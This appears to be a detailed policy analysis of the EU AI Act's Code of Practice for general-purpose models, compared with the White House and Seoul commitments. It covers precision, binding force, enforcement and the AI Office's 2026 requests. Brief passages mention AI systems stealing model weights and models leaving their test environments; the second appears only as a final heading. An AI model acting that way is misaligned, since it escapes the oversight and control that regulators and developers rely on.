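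Measure 4.1 of the Code sets stricter rules for the form of these thresholds. For each of the four risks that every assessment must cover, a company has to define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. It then applies its criteria with a safety margin in case, for example, tests underestimate the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. It must also justify in writing why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

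Measure 4.2 lets the company develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria. If they aren't, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the company must take appropriate measures before going ahead, including withholding, restricting or recalling the model if necessary. The Seoul commitment not to deploy a model is similar, but it doesn't mention recalling a model already on sale.

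Neither text specifies how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies have built equally capable models that can help a biology student make a known pathogen. Company A has set its limit at meaningful help for people with some scientific training, and Company B at help that would let experts design a new pathogen. Both limits are measurable, and both companies have written a justification. Company A has to hold its model back until its safeguards reduce the risk, while Company B can release its model immediately.

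Under the Code, Company B would at least have to defend its limit to the AI Office, and someone could object that the limit isn't "appropriate". The chapter uses this word throughout, requiring appropriate risk tiers, safety margins, risk scenarios, safeguards and monitoring after release. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

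So the meaning of "appropriate" depends partly on industry practice. This could make the Code more demanding over time, because a company that never changes its methods may fall below the standard as its competitors improve. It also means nobody can tell from the text alone what will be good enough in two years. If the whole industry does poor testing, that could become the accepted best practice, although the Code's repeated requirement for state-of-the-art methods provides some protection.

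The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code more harshly, arguing that it offers too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. This seems fair about thresholds, but less so about security or incident reporting. The paper also overstates the Code's precision by describing quantitative risk indicators as mandatory. The tiers must be measurable, but a company may express its risk estimates in words, and the chapter's own examples include "moderate" and "critical".

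### Why the drafters left so much open

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out performance indicators, which would have given companies specific yardsticks for each measure. The chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead and said not to expect the indicators in the final version.

The same draft sets out two principles that are hard to reconcile. Measures should be specific enough for companies to understand how to meet them, but the Code should also stay useful as the technology changes, for example by referring to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases and technical standards. The final text mostly follows the first principle for reporting and the second for safety itself. A deadline of five business days can stay the same for years, but a list of adequate tests for a model's hacking skill would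 soon be out of date.

The fixed numbers in the Code's definition of an attacker can become outdated. As AI makes hacking cheaper, €1 million will buy a stronger attack than it did when the drafters chose the figure. A company that prepared only for the attacker they imagined could then be less secure than they intended. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the company to consider its models' current and expected capabilities when it sets its Security Goal.

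Mixing precise rules with open standards is common in European law. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the competition rules in the Treaty of Rome. Its drafters banned price-fixing agreements by name, because they could identify that conduct in advance. To cover conduct they couldn't foresee, they added a general ban on agreements that distort competition and left the European Court to apply it. The Code's drafters had a similar reason to be vague about acceptable risk, since scientists still disagree about how to measure it. How well this works depends on who interprets "appropriate", which the precision score doesn't measure.

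### Public reporting, where the pledges are more precise

The Code scores lowest on public reporting, the only row in which both pledges score higher. The White House companies promise to publish a report on every significant new in-scope model they release to the public. The report should cover safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. People could disagree about which releases are "significant", and companies can withhold details about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. Even so, a reader can compare a published report with this list and see what is missing.

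The most precise Seoul promise is also about publication. Companies promised to publish their Frameworks by the Paris summit, so anyone could check then whether a company had done so. The promise of continuing transparency is less precise because it has exceptions.

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. But companies could interpret "necessary" differently, with one publishing summaries for every model and another almost never publishing them.

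The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is much more exact about what companies must document. For each item, its standard form indicates whether the information is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The amount of detail can depend on the recipient. Take a model with 73 billion parameters:

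- **The AI Office** can ask for the number to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10¹⁰.
- **National authorities and business customers** get only a size band, in this case 50 to 100 billion.
- **The public** has no right to either figure under the chapter, which merely encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information.

The AI Office can get the number of computing operations used in training to two significant figures, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. The form also asks for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and recommends lengths for many written answers, such as 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on how the company trained it. If a business customer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the company normally has 14 days to provide it. The company must keep old versions of the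 documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Taken alone, the form would score a 4 for precision. But it can't replace the White House reports, because companies use it to describe how they built a model and what the model is for. The White House clause mainly covers what the model can and can't do, and what went wrong in testing. Both cover intended uses and, to some extent, bias, since companies must say on the form how they looked for biases in their training data. Under the Code, companies report the results of safety tests in the Model Report instead.

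### Trying to score vague promises

The vague wording of the White House commitments made it hard for Wang and colleagues to assess whether companies had kept them. The text gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and then had to devise their own test for each one.

Wang and colleagues had the most trouble with the seventh commitment, on research into societal risks. In it, companies promise, among other things, to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children. To test the promise about teams, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had a trust and safety team and gave it adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. This test is sensible, but another researcher could just as reasonably have required that the team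 have the power to stop a launch.

The phrase "protecting children" was even harder to interpret. Meta received the point because it works with two organizations that fight child sexual exploitation, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse material. Wang and colleagues decided to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the goal. Under a stricter reading of the phrase, Meta would not have received the point.

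Companies also interpreted the promises differently from the researchers. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared something beyond what it had published. The White House text doesn't settle which reading is right.

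Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. They call this substantial agreement, although random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time, since each score was either 0 or 1 and slightly more than half of the final scores were 1s. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording and differences in how much detail the companies had published as core sources of the disagreements. The whole group settled the other 117 scores by discussion.

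Checking the Code's incident deadlines would take much less interpretation. In most cases, one would need only the type of harm, the date the company became aware of its model's role and the date of its first report. But the Code doesn't require companies to publish the reports they send to the authorities, so outside researchers would usually lack these dates.

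## How far is each one legally binding?

Breaking a White House or Seoul commitment is not in itself illegal. The Code is also voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the EU AI Act and apply even if a company breaks the Code, withdraws from it or never signs it. The Code therefore needs two obligation scores, one for the text alone and one for the text together with the Act.

### The two pledges

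The White House and Seoul texts both call their contents "voluntary commitments". That wording doesn't settle whether they are legally binding, because companies also enter binding contracts voluntarily. The 1992 forests statement is more explicit, with "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. Still, nothing in either pledge suggests that the companies meant to take on legal duties, and neither text provides for a court or a penalty. The companies also intended the White House commitments to lapse once regulation arrived, which would make little sense if the commitments were already law. Both pledges score 0–1 on the 0–5 obligation ladder.

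Consumer law gives the pledges a little legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A company that falsely advertises that outside experts test its models for dangerous capabilities could break this law if the claim would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers, but only if the company has told them it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable.

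That condition would exclude much of the White House and Seoul texts. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is neither firm nor easy to verify, while a promise to publish a Framework by a certain date is both. Consumer law also covers only misleading statements. A company that announces it will no longer follow a commitment isn't deceiving anyone, so these laws give it a reason to be honest about its promises but no reason to keep them.

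### What the Act requires of everyone

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act list what providers "shall" do, from keeping technical documentation to assessing systemic risks. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus law. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no changes to either article.

A provider can't set the limits on its own duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Commission, for example, decides whether a model above the computation threshold is exempt from Article 55. Both articles therefore score 5, compared with 3 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which states can leave on their own judgment.

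Article 56 connects these duties to the Code by instructing the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. In August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board were responsible for assessing whether a code did this, and both the Commission and the Board found the Code adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Commission's finding left the Code open to further monitoring and changes. Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission has assessed codes itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

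A finding of adequacy concerns the Code's text, not any company's conduct. It allows providers to rely on the Code when trying to show that they comply with the Act.

### What a signature changes

A senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. By signing, providers "signal their intent to adhere" to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). This wording is weaker than the Code's own, which sets out what signatories "commit" to and "will" do.

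The European Commission (2025) confirms in its questions and answers on signing that a signatory can also withdraw at any time, and it mentions no notice period or need to give reasons. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and if it updates the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. So a company that signed in 2025 hasn't agreed in advance to later changes.

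A company that signs the Code gets a more predictable relationship with its regulator. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. It expects to trust them more because they will be open about their methods. If it fines a signatory, it may reduce the fine because of commitments the company has carried out, but it doesn't have to.

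These benefits depend heavily on how the Commission chooses to act. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The right to rely on the Code as evidence is firmer because it comes from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act.

### Evidence of compliance, but not conclusive evidence

The Code's opening objectives describe it as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but add that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Suppose a signatory tests its model for hacking ability exactly as the Code requires, but researchers later find that the model can disable power stations in a way the tests missed. The company can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence that it took its duties seriously, but the Commission may still conclude that it failed to assess the risk adequately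 under Article 55.

Harmonised standards would protect a company better than the Code does. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Articles 53 and 55, a company that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. If a harmonised standard for model security existed and a company met it, the Commission would have to presume that the company's security was adequate unless it found reasons to conclude otherwise. A company that follows the Code gets no such presumption and has to show that it meets its duties, with the Code as its main evidence.

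The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Companies may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. If the standards bodies are too slow or produce an unsatisfactory standard, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

### The power to give a code general validity

Until July 2026, the Commission could have approved the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. Under the original Article 56, this would have given the Code "general validity within the Union". The AI Act didn't spell out what that would mean for a company that had refused to sign, but approval would at least have made it harder to treat the Code as a private arrangement between the signatories and the AI Office.

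The Commission never used this power on the Code and no longer has it. The Digital Omnibus removed it on the grounds that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm COBALT, dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still mention the power, so they are out of date on this point.

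Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the formal approval procedure. The Omnibus resolves this in its preamble by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Article 56 still allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules for all providers, by implementing act, if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission must keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives, so a later finding of inadequacy seems possible. Companies could then face detailed rules that apply whether or not they signed the Code.

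### One late report from three providers

Suppose attackers steal the weights of a model with systemic risk, and its provider tells the AI Office twelve days after finding out. The Commission's guidelines confirm that such a theft counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days, while the Code allows five. The consequences of the late report depend partly on what the company has signed.

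Mistral AI, a French developer, has signed all three chapters. A company in its position must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and has committed to do so in the way the Code describes. It uses its Framework, its Model Reports and the Code's documentation form to prove that it complies. The late report would break the Code unless the circumstances were exceptional, but the Act doesn't make breaking the Code an offence. The Commission could find an infringement only if it concluded that twelve days was an undue delay. The company could reply that it spent the time confirming the theft. That would be hard to argue, because it had accepted a five-day deadline that covers even suspected thefts and allows gaps in the first report.

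xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For the stolen weights, its position would be the same as Mistral's. The difference lies in Article 53, where, as the European Commission notes, xAI has to demonstrate compliance with the duties on transparency and copyright by other adequate means. It doesn't have to use the Code's documentation form, but it must still keep the documentation. If its web crawler departed from a measure in the copyright chapter, xAI would break no promise. It would still have to show that it had some other way to identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who refuse to have their work used.

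Meta has signed none of the chapters. If it reported a theft after twelve days, it wouldn't break any commitment under the Code, but it would still have the same legal duty as the signatories to report without undue delay. It also has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate to meet the other obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code and explains why the differences don't matter. Meta could choose another format, but it would probably have to explain why it needed twelve days when its competitors had agreed to five.

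The Code can affect even a company that rejects it, because it gives the regulator a worked example of adequate compliance. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that this could push companies like Meta to sign, provided the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently. Both groups have the same legal duties, and signing mostly changes how a company proves that it has met them.

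### Exemptions for "similarly safe" models

The Code's most elaborate exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The idea is that a company shouldn't have to repeat expensive tests for a model that is no more dangerous than one it already understands. The company starts by choosing a reference model that it knows well, which it can assume of any model it developed itself. It must then establish three things about the new model:

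- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. Suppose the reference model scores 40 percent on a hacking benchmark and 55 percent on a biology benchmark, while a new model scores 38 and 63 percent. The new model could qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but probably not on biological weapons. For cyberattacks, the company could skip outside evaluators before release and wouldn't have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualified for every risk, the company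 could also stop sending six-monthly updates.

This exemption seems reasonable for smaller versions of existing models, and a new flagship that is clearly more capable than its predecessors can't qualify. The company must also justify the exemption in its Model Report, so the AI Office can see the reasoning. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or follow the full procedure.

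The exemption has two weak points, though. First, a reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code was published doesn't need to, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new model with an old one when neither has had the outside evaluation that the Code normally requires. Second, benchmarks can become too easy. If both models score 100 percent, the new one passes the comparison even if it is much more capable, and the exemption then depends on the company's knowledge of other differences. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks should help, but only if someone keeps making harder ones.

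### Security, small companies and old models

The Code exempts models weaker than a freely downloadable one from its security commitment because thieves gain little by stealing a model when they can download a better one. But it doesn't specify how to compare the two models' capabilities, which is a problem if one is better at biology and the other at hacking. The exemption can also cover more models as the best downloadable model improves.

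The Code's exemption for weaker models doesn't release signatories from the Act. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk, with no such exemption. A signatory could therefore comply with the Code while leaving a weaker model unprotected, and still have to persuade the Commission that having no protection was adequate. The Commission might well agree, since it found the Code adequate with this exemption in it, but the Code can't guarantee that.

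Smaller companies get relief mainly from paperwork and organisational requirements. They may put less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can assign oversight of systemic risk to one board member instead of a committee, and they may ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. The preamble adds that they may be exempted from some reporting commitments. None of this lets a small company release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable.

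The promise to publish summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" is weak for a different reason. Article 55 doesn't expressly require companies to publish anything about safety. If a company decided that a public summary was unnecessary and the Commission disagreed, the Commission would struggle to show that the company had breached the Act. The promise to report incidents has much more support in the Act because it elaborates an explicit legal duty.

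Models released before August 2025 get an extra two years to comply, and the Commission's guidelines apply this extension to these models' entire lifecycle. That seems to include later updates, so a company may gain by updating an old model instead of launching a new one. Under the guidelines, companies also need not retrain old models to remove data if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify each case.

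For newer models, the European Commission promised that until its enforcement powers began, the AI Office would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### The obligation scores

| Text | Legally binding? | Obligation score |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | No | **0–1** |
| Seoul commitments | No | **0–1** |
| The Code alone | No | **1** |
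| The Code's measures, read with the Act | Indirectly; a provider must follow them or show that it complies by other adequate means | **3** |
| Articles 53 and 55 of the Act | Yes | **5** |

On its own, the Code scores barely higher than the pledges. Its language is firmer, but a company can withdraw at any time, and without the Act the Code would be recommendations that some companies had agreed to follow. It falls short of a 2, which describes a weak legal duty, because it creates no legal duty of its own. A more generous scorer might still give it a 2 because the Commission monitors whether signatories keep to it.

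When read together with the Act, the Code's individual measures score 3, the level for duties with conditions or escape clauses. For example, a company can replace the five-day deadline with its own procedure, but must then show that it satisfies Article 55. The public summaries are an exception, staying closer to 1 because the Act adds so little to them.

The Code is not binding, but following it is one way to meet duties under the Act, which is. A company that withdraws from the Code has to meet those duties another way, unless it also takes its models off the European market, whereas a company that abandons a White House commitment doesn't have to replace it with anything. Raustiala, who rejects degrees of obligation, would presumably object to the 3 and say that the Act is binding and the Code is not, which describes the two texts correctly but leaves out how they work together.

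## Who may interpret, check and enforce each one?

All three texts leave important words open to interpretation, so somebody has to decide what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard or an "intolerable" risk. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, the company that made the promise decides. Under the Code and the Act, the company decides first, but the Commission can disagree, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule either. The two delegation ladders measure this difference.

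| Text | Dispute resolution (0–6) | Rule-making and implementation (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | **0** | **0** |
| Seoul commitments | **0** | **0–1** |
| The Code alone | **0–1** | **2** |
| The Code, read with the Act | **5** | **6–7** |

The scores count the authority that someone holds on paper, whether or not they have used it.

The White House commitments score 0 on both ladders because they give nobody authority over the companies. The Seoul range extends to 1 because signatories seek input on their thresholds from their home governments and others. A government could respond by stating what it considers intolerable. Such a statement scores 1, but the company could ignore it.

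Without the Act, the Code would still have signatories send the AI Office confidential documents and let the Office ask for more. This is confidential monitoring, which scores a 2. But if a signatory stopped sending documents, the Office could only complain.

With the Act, the dispute resolution score rises to 5 rather than 6, because the Act gives customers, competitors and members of the public no right of their own to sue a model provider. Consumer organisations can bring some collective cases under a separate directive, so a generous scorer might choose 6. On the other ladder, the Commission's central enforcement would earn a 7, but the range starts at 6 because the AI Office can't impose a new version of the Code on companies that signed the old one.

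### No monitor for the pledges

Neither pledge created a body to check on the companies. The Seoul pledge set the Paris summit as the deadline for publishing Frameworks, but the governments that met there had no authority to accept or reject them, so a company could meet the deadline with a thin Framework. The New Delhi summit a year later didn't set up any such check either.

Outside researchers have done some of the checking. METR compared the Frameworks, and Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories. "Monitoring and publicity" scores a 3 on the ladder only if the parties gave the monitor its role, and they did not appoint these researchers. A company that refuses to answer the researchers' questions breaks no commitment.

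National AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, came closer to being monitors. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary and separate from both pledges, and the institute couldn't block a release because of its test results. The institutes also cooperate through an international network that, according to Christoph, is developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. This could make tests more comparable, but it doesn't authorize anyone to rule that a company has broken a Seoul commitment.

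### Asking for information

The Commission holds the Act's enforcement powers and exercises them through the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards informal technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't sufficient.

The AI Office's first formal power, under Article 91, is to ask any provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation, training-data summary, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for staying silent. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

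This power matters most for companies that haven't signed the Code, because signatories have already agreed to send the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports.

### Testing the model

If the answers don't settle whether a company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. Before asking for access, it may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

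*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to the model through the customer interface, and to its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it. Access can include everything available to the company's own employees.

The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum speed for the testers' connection, so a company can't comply by offering access too slow to be useful. The Commission can require the company to switch off any logging of what the testers do, because a company that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them.

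Outside experts can run the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. When the Commission appoints them, it has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. This could be difficult because AI companies are major customers for outside testing, and Christoph warns that there are already few qualified evaluators. A company can object to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent, but the Commission decides. Under the Code, by contrast, the company chooses its own outside evaluators.

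### Ordering changes or removing the model

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk. It can order a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so the AI Office can't go straight from an unsatisfactory letter to demanding new safeguards on this ground.

The company may offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often get an investigation closed by promising to change their conduct. The process could also make a voluntary promise legally binding on one company. For example, a signatory that agreed in this way to use five outside evaluators could no longer argue that two were "adequate".

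In the most serious cases, the Commission can require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This normally happens late in the enforcement process. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. To order them, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points at first sight to a breach of the Act.

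### Fines

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. In theory, a company with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 30 percent of its turnover, but the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, which should protect small firms from a fine that large.

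Christoph estimates that a 3 percent fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent and its law on online platforms up to 6 percent, so the Act isn't especially severe. But the Commission fines model providers itself, while the privacy law is enforced by national authorities, some of which have been slow.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents on the file. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but can reopen it if the company gave misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

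The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, according to the text of the regulation in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the conduct continues, the five years start when it ends. A small office therefore doesn't have to pursue every case at once.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also gives a role to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald among the members. Both helped draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and they can now advise the AI Office on how to interpret the Code's vague wording.

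The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects, for example, that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert must set out the relevant facts and reasons and win a simple majority. That would be 31 votes if all 60 members voted. A third of the members, or 20, can also ask the Commission to request information from a company.

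The AI Office can refuse such a request, and an alert allows it to investigate but doesn't require it to. The panel's independence also helps because the AI Office would have a hard time explaining why it ignored an alert from a majority of its own experts if the model later caused harm.

### What the courts can review

A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. The Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The courts can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, if they find them unlawful. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend such an order, so the model could stay off the market during the case unless a judge grants a suspension.

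EU judges interpret the law for themselves, but they usually give regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments. A court would therefore decide what kind of risk assessment Article 55 requires, but it would probably be more hesitant to overrule the AI Office on whether a particular biology test was good enough. No court has yet ruled on the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain where judges will draw this line.

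### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left the AI Office's powers over models mostly unchanged. The main loss was the option, never used, of giving a code general validity. Christoph analysed the proposal in May, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and found that it didn't directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's list of powers at the start of enforcement also matches the sequence above.

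The proposal did give the AI Office more to supervise. The Office now also enforces the Act's rules for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, so a company's model and the chatbot it builds on that model have the same regulator. It does the same for AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities enforce the rules for most other systems.

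### Who gains from vague wording

Vague wording gives discretion to whoever has final authority to interpret it. For example, the Code's signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model, and a company might choose two. If the Seoul commitments used the same words, the company could declare two adequate, and a critic could only disagree in public.

Under the Code and the Act, the AI Office can ask the company to justify using two evaluators. It also receives competitors' Model Reports, so it can compare the answer with what they do. If it concludes that two evaluators couldn't have found the model's main risks, it can argue that the company failed to assess those risks under Article 55. The company then has to add evaluators, persuade the Commission that its other tests were sufficient, or eventually go to court.

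A precise rule would limit the AI Office as well as the company. If the Code required three evaluators, a signatory with three could be fairly confident that the AI Office wouldn't ask for five. The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk open, which gives the AI Office a say in it. The Seoul commitments leave the same question open, but nobody outside the company has authority to answer it. Two documents with similar precision scores can therefore leave a company very different amounts of freedom.

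This argument has limits. The Commission has to show that a company broke the Act, which is harder when the duty is vague. The company also knows far more about its model than the AI Office does. A regulator can also use its discretion to be lenient. If the AI Office accepted two evaluators from one large company, other signatories would have good reason to stop at two. And whenever the AI Office lacks the time to examine a company's choices, the company in practice regains the discretion.

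### Guidance that binds nobody

Companies want to know how the AI Office will read the Code before it acts against them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is meant to help. The report, which the EU's Publications Office published on 28 October, covers Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

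Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility: supervising how the company handles risk (risk oversight), managing the risks themselves (risk ownership), supporting and monitoring that work, and checking whether the whole process is adequate (risk assurance). The remaining measures require the company to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to have a healthy attitude to risk.

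The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as the measure most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure as lawyers interpret legislation, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the measure's purpose. It also considers proportionality and the principle of *effet utile*, which favours a reading that makes a rule effective. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist.

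The code remains voluntary even though the lawyers' report interprets it as if it were a statute. The report can't rank above the Commission's own guidelines, which aren't binding either, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring the report's checklist. The checklist may still matter in practice, because the AI Office could use it as a ready set of questions, and a company that followed it would have a good answer.

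The Signatory Taskforce has even less formal authority. It brings together the AI Office and companies that signed the Code to discuss how to apply it. The Act gives the group no power to make rules or settle disputes, so its understandings wouldn't bind the Commission, a court or a company that hadn't signed. It mainly helps signatories interpret the Code in the same way, which could make the Code clearer but also gives the companies a regular chance to argue for a lenient interpretation.

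The report and the Taskforce's discussions are at most recommendations, which score a 2 on the rule-making ladder. The Code and the Act together score high because the Commission has the power to act on its own interpretation.

### A cooperative first year

Until August 2026 the AI Office had to rely on the technical compliance dialogues, because it couldn't yet force companies to cooperate. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, saw this supervision firsthand and calls it very cooperative. The dialogues were private, so outsiders can't tell how often the AI Office asked companies for changes or whether they agreed.

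Access to models also depended on goodwill in this period. For instance, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access would become mandatory in August.

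The AI Office opened several channels for outsiders when enforcement began. People who work with a provider can report possible violations securely through a whistleblower tool. Companies that build on someone else's model can report its provider. If such a report leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear from the company that complained before closing the case. Anyone can use the complaint tool, but it is designed for complaints about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot, and not about the models underneath them.

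### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's report of 26 August fits that date, as it places the first use of the powers in "this week". Some later articles mention only the October requests, which were a separate set about safety incidents.

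Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, but she didn't name them. The requests covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

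These questions resemble the Code's measures on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. They may also show companies how the AI Office reads the Act. For example, Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying the threat, but a question about AI stealing a model suggests that the AI Office is thinking of AI as well as human hackers.

The AI Office sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. The office was therefore following up on gaps it already knew about.

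In May, Christoph said the AI Office could either begin by asking every signatory to show how it was carrying out the Code, which would make requests a routine part of supervision, or wait for a specific failure. The Office did something in between: it acted within weeks, but Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. She named no companies, so outsiders can't check whether non-signatories such as Meta got more questions than signatories, as the Commission's guidelines had suggested they would.

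### Models that left their test environments

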